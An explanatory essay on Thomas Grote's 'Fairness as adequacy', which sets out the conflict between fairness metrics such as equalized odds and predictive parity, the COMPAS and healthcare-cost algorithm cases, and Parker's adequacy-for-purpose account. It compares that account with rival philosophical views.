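# Thomas Grote's "Fairness as adequacy": judging a model's fairness by its purpose and setting

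## What is the dispute over fairness metrics that the paper enters?

Thomas Grote is a philosopher of machine learning who focuses on medicine. In *Fairness as adequacy*, published in AI and Ethics (online in 2023, in print in 2024), he proposes judging a model's fairness by whether the model is adequate for its purpose in the social setting where people use it. It is more common to judge fairness by a fixed statistical score, but there are several reasonable scores, and a model usually cannot do well on all of them at once.

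### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, most simply two: this patient will have a heart attack within the year, or will not. Developers train it on records of past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting its settings after each wrong answer, and hope that the result also works for patients outside the records. Some classifiers give a bare yes or no. Others give a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* has the example of a tool that helps a court set bail, which could label people high or low risk or could give each a figure between 0 and 1. A figure turns into a yes or no once somebody picks a threshold and treats every score above it as a positive prediction. ("Positive" only means that the model predicts the outcome. For a defendant it is bad news.)

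Comparing a model's predictions with the actual outcomes gives four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Nearly all the quantities in the dispute are ratios of these counts. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it rightly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of them it misses. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, and it does not depend on the model.

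A fairness metric is a statistical condition on a model's outputs or errors, compared across social groups, that people use to call the model fair or unfair. The two that matter most here are equalized odds and predictive parity. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, holds when false positive rates and true positive rates are the same in every group. Predictive parity holds when a positive prediction is correct equally often in every group. Equalized odds compares people who have the same actual outcome, whereas predictive parity compares people who received a positive prediction. If a model predicts reoffending, a defendant who would never reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who sees a "high risk" label has reason to care how often that label is correct.

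A simpler metric, statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same proportion of each group. But if the groups have different base rates, a classifier that is right about every person violates it. According to *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018), this weakness motivated equalized odds, which a perfect classifier always satisfies.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. American courts have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they went on to reoffend, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that Black defendants who did not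 reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, Black defendants were only about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. Among defendants with a high-risk rating, Black and white people reoffended at similar rates, so predictive parity held. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, checked a closely related condition, calibration, which requires that any given score go with the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the person's race. COMPAS passed that as well. (The two conditions can come apart. If one group's high-risk defendants mostly score 10 and the other's mostly sit just above the threshold, each score can mean the same thing for everyone while the label "high risk" does not.)

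Castro, in *Just Machines*, observes that both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova's reanalysis of 6,150 defendants from the same data supports this. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or above, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs. The gap remained even at 7, which some critics had considered a more suitable cutoff than ProPublica's 4. Further analysis of the data could not settle the argument, because the two sides disagreed over which numbers count as unfairness.

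### Why the conditions collide

Even a better tool that passes both tests would be hard to build, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
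| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, because the model has the same error rates in both groups. But predictive parity fails badly, because 80% of flags in group A are correct, compared with 50% in group B. This gap arises even with equal error rates because group B has many more people who can be wrongly flagged and many fewer who can be rightly flagged.

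Chouldechova gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate, all for one group. The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the true positive rate. The formula holds however the model works, because it follows from the four counts. A group of N people has (1 − FNR) × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two expressions into that ratio and solving for FPR gives the formula. For group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as in the table.

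Now suppose someone adjusts the model so that flags in group B are also right 80% of the time, and leaves the true positive rate alone. By the identity, the new false positive rate for group B is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Predictive parity now holds, but equalized odds no longer does, because an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. ProPublica complained about this kind of disparity, which here results from fixing the one the other side cared about.

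For both conditions to hold, PPV, FNR and FPR must each be the same in the two groups. The only other term in the formula is p/(1 − p), so the base rates must be equal too. The exceptions are a model with a PPV of 1, which makes the middle factor zero because it never raises a false alarm, and a useless model that never flags anyone correctly. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with the same PPV and FNR for both groups would have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, however well its makers built it. The FNR was actually lower for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

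Working at about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that need no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group, so that of the people given a probability of 30%, about 30% have the outcome;
- an equal average score, across groups, for the people who have the outcome;
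- an equal average score, across groups, for the people who do not.

The second and third generalize equal error rates. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. This is a little stricter than the identity, which also allows for a model that raises no false alarms but misses some people. The theorem excludes that case because calibration constrains low scores as well as high ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning the scores, including by a panel of people.

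Neither result gives a reason to prefer one condition over another. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to handle the conflict. The mathematics also takes the base rate as given, which is a big assumption in criminal justice. The target variable, the quantity a model is trained to predict, is usually a new arrest, which serves as a measurable proxy for a new crime. Castro points out that for many kinds of crime, Black and white people offend at similar rates, but the police arrest Black people much more often. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect differences in policing. The identity would still hold for the recorded figures, but it would be odd to treat those figures as a neutral fact that excuses the tool.

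Chouldechova's point most relevant to Grote goes beyond the arithmetic. She insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the harm from unequal error rates depends on what people do with the score. She illustrates this with a rule that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The expected difference in penalty between two groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in the groups' chances of a high-risk rating. If the repaired model above were used with penalties of one year and three years, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve on average 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 years (between three and four months) more than their counterparts in group B. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help in staying out of trouble. There a high rating may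 be a benefit, and the same false positive rates would not lead to extra punishment for anyone.

Philosophers still have not settled the matter. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that procedural fairness in computation rests on a single formal criterion, and presents this as a minority view.

### Grote's earlier work on medicine

Grote came to the question of fairness through medicine. In 2022, he and the ethicist Geoff Keeling published two papers that focus less on a model's statistics and more on what happens to the patient.

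The first, Grote and Keeling's *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, distinguishes three things people might mean by a biased algorithm. In the formal sense, an algorithm is biased if it is less accurate for patients with some property than for patients without it. An algorithm that was less accurate for golfers would be formally biased, though hardly anyone would think it morally wrong. The substantive sense includes the reason for the difference. The training data may have contained few Black patients or recorded the decisions of prejudiced doctors, or the developers may have chosen the wrong thing to predict. As an example of the last, Grote and Keeling cite a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' medical needs from their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with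 the same risk score. The normative sense concerns what makes some of these biases wrong.

They favour a metric that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls error ratio parity. As they read it, false positives and false negatives need not be equally common in each group so long as the resulting harms are fairly spread. A skin-cancer model might miss slightly more cancers in Black patients and raise slightly more false alarms in white patients, and still be fair if the harms balance. They leave open how to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. They also concede that the metric is purely formal. It does not specify which groups to compare, and one could satisfy it just by making the better-off group worse off.

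Grote and Keeling take their account of fairness from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. In medicine, a patient has a claim on a resource if they need it. Grote and Keeling think it follows immediately that an algorithm that is more accurate for some groups than others will produce unfair allocations. That inference seems too quick as a guide to who loses out, because extra errors in a group may mean too much care for its members or too little, and overall accuracy does not distinguish the two.

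Both papers rely mainly on a distinction between the algorithmic decision, which is the model's output, and the final decision, which is the diagnosis or treatment the clinician chooses. If a model is less accurate for some group, and the clinician knows by how much and corrects for it, the patient has no grounds for complaint. The final decision can also be unfair even when the model satisfies every fairness metric, because of how people use its output. Grote and Keeling describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people saw algorithmic risk assessments of defendants and then made their own. The participants tended to shift the risk upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones.

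Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, go further and defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which work better for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones. Their example is a model by Pierson and colleagues that estimates the severity of knee pain from X-rays. The standard grading scale was developed in the 1960s from a white British population, and it explains little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. The new model, trained on a more diverse sample and on patients' own pain reports, explains much more. Grote and Keeling explicitly assume that it is also more accurate for Black patients than for white ones.

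Grote and Keeling then suppose that the clinician is 70% accurate for Black patients and 90% accurate for white patients, and that the algorithm has the reverse accuracies. They say that averaging the two judgments would give 80% accuracy for everybody, and that letting each handle the cases where it is more confident would give 90%. These figures are more assumed than derived. Averaging two opinions gives the average of their accuracies only under particular assumptions about when they err together, and the 90% requires each one's confidence to track its reliability very closely. Grote and Keeling are more worried about the ethics of the crude version, in which the algorithm reads the X-rays of Black patients and the clinician reads those of white patients. They call this potentially degrading, and note that it would give the clinician no reason to improve.

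A harder problem is that moving the test to the final decision does not resolve the conflict between metrics. Final diagnoses also have false positive rates and base rates, and the identity applies to them as it does to a model's output. Equal accuracy does not prevent the conflict either. The model in the table above is right about exactly 80% of people in each group, but its flags are far less reliable in group B. Grote and Keeling restate the impossibility result and say that developers will have to decide, for instance, whether false positives or false negatives matter more in a clinic, but they offer no rule for deciding.

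They do list conditions that an affirmative algorithm must meet before a hospital may use it. The first, which they call purposiveness, is that the algorithm must be "an adequate means for a given purpose". Its function should also not drift over time, the people it affects should have a say, and there should be evidence from real clinics that it works. The wording of the first condition is close to the title of Grote's next paper on fairness, and to adequacy-for-purpose, the view that a model should be judged by whether it serves a stated purpose for given users and circumstances. They apply this condition to the knee model. A higher pain score makes a patient more likely to qualify for surgery, which helps if the cause of the pain is in the knee. Pierson and colleagues assumed that it was, without a causal explanation. If the pain comes from stress or physically demanding work, the symptoms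 are likely to return after the operation, and the more accurate pain score will have led more Black patients to have surgery that harms them.

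## What does it mean to judge fairness by adequacy for a purpose?

The worry about the knee model was that an accurate pain score could still lead patients to the wrong treatment. Making that worry precise requires an account of what makes a model adequate. Philosophers of science have developed such an account for models of storms, rivers and the climate.

### Parker's account of adequacy

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether the whole model is true. The broader question makes little sense for most models, because they contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, such as simplified physics. Scientists often say that a good match with observations confirms a model, but this can mislead, because people who trust a model for its past successes may also trust other results that the simplifications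 have distorted.

She uses "purpose" to mean a goal. The goal may be epistemic, concerning knowledge (predicting, explaining, teaching), or practical, such as protecting people from a natural hazard or raising a firm's profits. A practical goal usually includes an epistemic one. In a Rhine delta study that she cites several times, the practical goal is efficient flood protection and a supply of fresh water, and the model is used to predict roughly how different policies would affect the water.

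She defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate in an *instance* of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a *type* of use if, on occasions of that type, the user is very likely to achieve the purpose.

The definition for instances allows for luck. A climate scientist who correctly concludes that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming has used an adequate model on that occasion, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. The definition for types requires reliability, which a hospital needs from a model it runs on thousands of patients. How likely success has to be depends partly on how much is at stake.

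A type of use combines the users, how they use the model, and the surrounding circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its makers want it to predict whether the surge at certain places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. They want it to work for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure, as long as there are no power cuts and the climate is like today's. Even if the model is adequate for these forecasters, it might not be for other users.

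Adequacy therefore depends jointly on the target (the part of the world that the model represents), the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. An evaluator cannot determine the right level of detail by looking at the target alone. Parker describes a model whose equations are very accurate but so complex that its users cannot find the explanation in them. Those users would understand more from a cruder model. In another of her cases, a simplification in a model amplifies the errors in its starting data. The same model might predict well if its users had a better method of estimating that data.

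Adequacy therefore differs from representational accuracy, which is how closely a model matches its target. We can in principle assess accuracy one feature at a time. Adequacy is hard to assess this way because errors in one part of a model may cancel errors in another, or someone may correct them afterwards, as weather forecasters do with known biases. Test results for adequacy also generalize less well to new settings. An accurate model should fit good observations wherever it is tested, whereas an adequate one may do worse in a place where staff collect less data.

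An obvious objection is that a faithful model shouldn't be called inadequate when a sloppy method or a confused user causes the bad results. Parker replies that the verdict covers only that kind of use, and that the same model may be adequate in many others. Scientists often want to know whether a model will work with the imperfect methods they have. The verdict also doesn't commit anyone to changing the model, since it may be better to fix the method. That seems right for a research group, which controls both the model and the method. But a hospital and the company that sold it a model can agree that the model is inadequate on the wards and still disagree about which of them has to act.

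### From adequacy to fairness

Parker's paper does not discuss fairness. The title of Grote's paper connects fairness to adequacy and calls the result a "sociotechnical view on model evaluation". A sociotechnical system is a model together with the people, institutions, rules and practices through which its outputs take effect. The argument below is a reconstruction from that title, Parker's account and Grote's earlier papers with Keeling. Its steps and examples do not come from the text of *Fairness as adequacy*, and it cannot settle whether Grote got the idea from Parker. At least one other paper, *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, explicitly connects adequacy and fairness by applying Parker's account to machine learning, and concludes that a narrow, statistical notion of fairness is unhelpful.

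On this reconstruction, a fairness metric covers too little to serve as the test of fairness. In Parker's terms, it captures part of the relation between model and target, and leaves out the user, the method and most of the circumstances. Suppose two hospitals run the same model on identical patients and get the same number of true and false positives and negatives in every group, so that any metric computed from those counts is the same for both. But in one hospital a nurse phones each flagged patient, while the other sends a letter in English that some patients cannot read. The second hospital has a fairness problem that cannot show up in any metric on the model's outputs.

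*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) identifies similar assumptions in how the field evaluates models generally, including that evaluators can abstract from a model's context, that they can quantify its impacts, and that different kinds of failure are equivalent. Fairness metrics rest on the same assumption about context. They handle kinds of failure somewhat better, since equalized odds separates false positives from missed cases. But errors of the same kind still count equally, so missing a cancer that a doctor will catch next month counts as much as missing one that nobody will catch in time.

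On a definition in Parker's style, a model would be fair in a given type of use if the people using it that way are very likely to achieve a legitimate purpose for each group it affects. The words "legitimate" and "for each group" add conditions that Parker doesn't state.

The definition has to mention groups because a high overall success rate can hide poor results for one of them. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients belong to a majority group, and doctors using the model choose the right treatment for 98% of them. For the other 10% of patients, the doctors choose correctly only 70% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%, or 95.2%. A hospital could reasonably call that "very likely" to succeed, though three in ten minority patients get the wrong treatment. An evaluator could expose the problem by treating each group's patients as a separate type of use and requiring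 adequacy in each. Parker's framework permits this, because it lets evaluators specify types of use fairly narrowly, but it doesn't require them to compare groups. That requirement comes from a prior belief that the groups are owed something.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes a hypothetical medical support system that is accurate on many datasets and withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. In another region, it could still do harm if doctors trusted it too much or too little, or if patients feared it or felt that it misunderstood them. A model's technical ability to transfer is weak evidence about how doctors and patients will respond to it. The same paper mentions a system trained to classify pastries that learned to identify cancer cells. That is impressive, but a clinic could not learn from it how its own staff would use the system. The method of use also includes the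 threshold for a positive prediction, what happens to the people who get one, and whether a clinician can overrule it. The circumstances include whether patients can get to a treatment and pay for it.

Metrics still serve as evidence of fairness or unfairness. Parker points out that until someone says *how* a scientific model is supposed to serve its purpose, it is often unclear how closely its parts should match observations. Similarly, how much a difference in error rates matters depends on how the model is used. If doctors act directly on a model's output, a higher false negative rate in one group means that a larger share of its sick members go untreated, which is strong evidence of unfairness. If the doctors know about the gap and correct for it, as Grote and Keeling imagine, it is much weaker evidence. Sometimes satisfying a metric would be a bad sign. *Demarcating value demarcation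 in ML* gives the example of statistical parity in medicine. Some diseases affect some groups more than others, so a model could flag equal shares of each group only by making mistakes.

Judging fairness by adequacy for a purpose gives a principled reason to ignore some metrics in some settings. But equalized odds and predictive parity still conflict when a model's purpose gives people reason to care about both.

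### An algorithm that predicted costs

A model can predict its target variable very well and still be inadequate for its purpose. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* discusses a tool for academic recruitment that scores the sentiment of sentences in applicants' CVs. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. Even if it labelled every sentence correctly, a university would learn more about who writes enthusiastically than about who would do the job well.

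The American healthcare algorithm that Grote and Keeling cite has much better evidence behind it, though it is used here only to illustrate the reconstructed view. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and a commercial algorithm scored patients for the programme. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

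The algorithm was built to predict healthcare costs and did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with patients' later costs and with their health. The algorithm did well on cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But it did not do well on health. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%. This gap arose because Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients.

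To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer allocation. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In Parker's terms, the case compares with the storm-surge model like this:

| | Storm-surge model | Healthcare algorithm |
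|---|---|---|
| Goal | Predict dangerous surges within 48 hours | Give extra care to the patients who need it most |
| Target | Sea level at places on the coast | Patients' health |
| Users | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | Hospital staff and doctors |
| Method | A set forecasting procedure | Automatic selection above one threshold, a doctor's judgment above a lower one |
| Circumstances | Power for the computers, a climate like today's | Unequal access to care |

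The target in this table is patients' health, but the target *variable* was cost, and the harm came from the difference. Anyone who checked calibration against costs would have judged the algorithm fair. It may well have been adequate for another purpose, such as forecasting the hospital's spending. It was inadequate for distributing care largely because of the circumstances listed in the table. In a country where equally ill people received equal treatment, cost would track illness similarly in every group, and the same model might be adequate.

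Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, argue that people should judge data, as well as models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. Cost records can be good for accounting but poor as a measure of need. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this standard can fail as a tool of evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Hospitals have that separation too. A clerk who enters a bill has no care programme in mind, and a developer who downloads a million bills may not know which patients never came in. Each may work carefully by their own standards while nobody checks whether the data suit the final purpose.

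A defender of metrics can reply, with good reason, that the algorithm had a bad target variable, and that replacing it and recomputing calibration reveals the bias without any philosophy of adequacy. Obermeyer and colleagues did something close to this when they checked the scores against chronic conditions. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for a software package that helps developers assess fairness, likewise traces many harms to the way people translate a real-world problem into a machine learning one. It discusses this under construct validity, which concerns whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.

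The reply is about half right. A metric did detect the harm, but only after the researchers chose to compare the scores with health, which they did because of the programme's purpose. Their measure of health, the number of chronic conditions, is also a proxy, since extra appointments would not always help the sickest patients most. The researchers also trained three new models to predict total costs, avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and chronic conditions. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with the model for total costs and 26.7% with the one for chronic conditions. These figures differ from those in the simulation because they come from the new models. Accuracy cannot decide between the models, because each predicts a different outcome. Someone has to ask which variable best serves the programme, and adequacy-for-purpose puts that question at the start of an evaluation.

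### Serving an unjust purpose well

Suppose an insurer used the same cost predictions to find customers who rarely claim, and then spent less on keeping them healthy. The model would suit the insurer's purpose, but Black patients would lose out much as they did before. Parker counts raising a firm's profits as a purpose without asking whether the firm earns them fairly. That is reasonable in a theory of scientific models, but it means a model can be adequate for its purpose without being fair.

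*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* responds that people should sometimes reject a purpose outright. Its example is the use of an open-source language model from Meta to create sexual chatbots that take part in violent and illegal acts. The paper argues that no model would be adequate for this purpose, but that is wrong by Parker's definition, under which the model is adequate if its users reliably get what they want from it. The objection is to what they want, and it requires a moral argument. The paper is more convincing when it asks evaluators to establish that a purpose is acceptable before they consider adequacy.

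Another option is to include fairness in the purpose itself. Parker allows goals that constrain how people reach them, such as predicting an event correctly *and* for roughly the right reasons. A hospital could aim to give extra care to the patients who need it most, whatever their race. A model adequate for that goal would be fair in at least that respect. But people must then decide what is fair before they evaluate the model. Two people who disagree about what a fair allocation is will set different goals, and each may correctly find a different model adequate.

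A model can also be inadequate without being unfair. If it is useless for every patient, no group has a special complaint about it. On Broome's proportional account of fairness, a hospital that wastes money on such a model may let all its patients down without treating any of them unfairly relative to the others.

A further difficulty arises when the people a model assesses are not the people its purpose is meant to serve. This is easy to miss in medicine, where they are usually the same people, so a model that is adequate for a group of patients generally benefits them. A criminal court, however, may use a risk score to protect the public. The score could serve that purpose equally well in two neighbourhoods while leading the court to detain many more harmless defendants from one of them. It would then be adequate for a legitimate purpose in both places, but the defendants could still object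 to the burden they bear for other people's safety. A limit on that burden has to come from something other than the goal of public safety.

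## How does the view differ from other answers to the conflict between metrics?

The adequacy view leaves the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity in place, while other philosophers and computer scientists have tried to remove it or to show that it matters less than it seems. Grote discusses one of these attempts, Fabian Beigang's rewriting of the metrics, in a 2026 paper with the philosopher Alice Huang. Most of the comparisons with the adequacy view below extend the reconstruction above, and Grote might not accept them.

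### Finding the right metric

The conflict between metrics poses no dilemma if only one of them is a real requirement of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) lists eleven statistical criteria and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that might be necessary for fairness. He relies on a case in which an obviously fair predictor violates the other ten.

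Each person in the case gets a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and people go at random into two rooms. An algorithm reads the mark, reports it as the person's probability of heads, and predicts heads if the figure is above 50%. It ignores the rooms. No algorithm could do better, because the coin's bias is all there is to know before the toss. Suppose the coins fall out like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
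|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so the impossibility results don't explain why the error rates differ. They differ because the coins in room B are closer to 50-50, which makes them harder to predict. Calibration still holds, since a given mark means the same thing in either room. It would be odd to say that the algorithm treats the people in room B unfairly.

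Hedden allows that violating one of the ten criteria may be some evidence of bias, but he denies that it amounts to unfairness or guarantees it. Grant takes the opposite side in *Equalized Odds is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023).

One reply to Hedden is that people differ from coins in a morally important way. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes an argument that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. In Hedden's example, a mark of 75% describes the person's own coin. A defendant's 75% risk score is usually based on how often *other* people with similar records were rearrested, and the defendant may have little in common with them beyond their answers to a questionnaire. If the questionnaire is more informative about one group, there will be more mistakes about members of the other group, who can reasonably ask why nobody collected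 better information about them. This weakens the inference from coins to people, but it doesn't establish that equalized odds is necessary, because some groups may be harder to predict however good the questionnaire is.

Hedden and defenders of the adequacy view agree that unequal error rates alone don't make a model unfair. But Hedden is mainly concerned with predictions, and he thinks an algorithm can be perfectly fair even if people put its predictions to terrible uses. On the adequacy view, a model can't be judged fair or unfair until someone specifies its use. A follower of Hedden could say that the healthcare algorithm predicted costs fairly and the hospital then used the predictions unfairly, while a follower of the adequacy view would call the algorithm itself unfair in that use. Both descriptions cover the same harm, but Hedden's makes it easier for a developer to deliver a calibrated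 predictor and leave its use to the customer.

### Repairing the metrics

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), Beigang keeps equalized odds and predictive parity but modifies them so that a model can satisfy both. His thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), explains that the modification uses matching, a method from causal inference. To test a drug, for example, a researcher might compare each treated patient with an untreated patient of the same age and health, so that she doesn't mistake effects of age for effects of the drug. Similarly, an evaluator can compare members of two social groups who are alike in relevant respects.

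An invented example shows how this can remove the conflict. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the first table above. In both groups, 60% of people with a long criminal record reoffend, compared with 10% of people with a short one. The model flags everyone with a long record. To match the groups, an evaluator picks 200 people with long records and 200 with short records from each group.

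| | All of A | All of B | Matched A | Matched B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long records | 800 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Short records | 200 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% | 31% | 31% |

Predictive parity holds in the full groups, but equalized odds fails badly. Both hold in the matched groups because matching equalized the base rates.

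In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (2026), Grote and Huang treat Beigang's work as a notable case of conceptual engineering, or revising a concept so that it does its job better. On their account, he clarifies what motivates each criterion, modifies the criterion while keeping its intuitive appeal, and then proves that a model can satisfy both modified versions. They also argue that machine learning researchers will take up a revised concept only if they can put it into operation: "a criterion that cannot be tested risks becoming idle". That standard seems to favour Beigang's criteria over adequacy for a purpose, which is much harder to turn into a test.

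However, matching requires someone to decide which respects are relevant. The model in the table still wrongly flags 320 people in group A and 80 in group B, and anyone who relies on the matched comparison has accepted a long record as a legitimate reason for a flag. If the police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, a long record doesn't mean the same thing in both groups, and matching on it hides the problem. On the adequacy view, an evaluator would have to ask what a record measures before using it. Matching also resolves the conflict in this example only because people with similar records reoffend at the same rate in both groups. If they didn't, the matched groups would have different base rates and the conflict would return.

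Beigang's *Yet Another Impossibility Theorem in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) presents a further impossibility result, for equalized odds, predictive parity and counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group.

In other work, Beigang separates two problems that a decision system can have. Its predictions may contain systematic errors about a group, or its decisions may distribute goods unjustly. He thinks they need different kinds of solution. The adequacy view combines them in one test, which has a drawback. If patients in one group get the wrong treatment, the model is inadequate for them, but we can't tell from that verdict alone whether to fix the predictions or the way the hospital allocates care.

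More recently, philosophers have asked how fixed the conflict is. Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, discuss Otto Sahlgren's proposal to apply philosophical work on feasibility to the impossibility results, which led him to a cautiously optimistic view. They agree that the debate would gain from these tools. One reason to think so is that policy can change base rates. In the first invented example, satisfying predictive parity made the false positive rate four times as high in group A as in group B. If better housing or drug treatment brought group A's base rate down to 30%, the ratio would be about 1.7. This fits the adequacy view well, since Parker's circumstances of use can also change, and a model that is inadequate today might be adequate in ten years. But future changes in base rates don't help a judge who has to decide about a defendant now.

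### Choosing a metric for the context

A team that has to ship a model may find all this too abstract. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) note that the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to document performance for specific groups of people, but defines neither bias nor fairness. Barr and colleagues offer a flowchart for selecting a metric, based on twelve criteria that include how people will assess the model and what biases the data contain.

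Those who favor flowcharts for choosing a metric agree with the adequacy view that no single metric suits every context. They also recognize that a model can contain unwanted bias without producing unfair outcomes, and that unfair outcomes can have other causes. But in a flowchart, facts about the context only determine which statistic to compute, and the model then passes or fails on that statistic. To judge adequacy, an evaluator also needs facts about the context *after* computing the statistic, because those facts affect whether the model achieves its purpose.

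A hospital can choose a fairness metric well and still serve one group much worse. Suppose it wants a model for cancer screening and reasonably decides that missed cancers matter most, so it picks equal false negative rates as its metric. The model meets this standard by finding 90 of every 100 cancers in each of two groups. But 95% of the patients it flags in one group get a biopsy in time, compared with 70% in the other, where people live further from the clinic. As a result, out of every 100 people with cancer, about 86 in the first group and 63 in the second get timely care.

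A flowchart that ends in a metric also can't lead to recommendations such as running a minibus to the clinic or not using the model. But a team can work through twelve criteria in a reasonable time, whereas it is unclear how many facts about transport, biopsies and the like an evaluator must collect before declaring a model adequate.

### Treating metrics as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that satisfying a fairness metric is potential evidence that a system is fair, and violating it is potential evidence that the system is unfair. Whether it counts as evidence in a particular case depends on the system's task and on what people already know about the setting. Fleisher points out that developers check finished systems against a metric, which makes sense if every fair system satisfies it. They also constrain training so that systems satisfy a metric,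 which makes sense if every system that satisfies it is fair. He rejects both assumptions because each has counterexamples for every proposed metric.

In one of his examples, college applicants receive a score from 1 to 10. Men with a score of 7 have a 70% chance of graduating, compared with 60% for women with the same score. This failure of calibration matters because admissions committees would have a reason to prefer men over women with equal scores.

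Fleisher also notes that ordinary training for accuracy often produces calibrated systems without any special effort. Calibration is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose 95% of fair systems and 90% of unfair ones are calibrated. Learning that a system is calibrated then multiplies the odds that it is fair by 95/90, or about 1.06. Learning that it isn't calibrated multiplies them by 5/10, which halves them. If the real figures are close to these, the finding that COMPAS was calibrated did little to show that it was fair, though the opposite finding would have counted more heavily against it.

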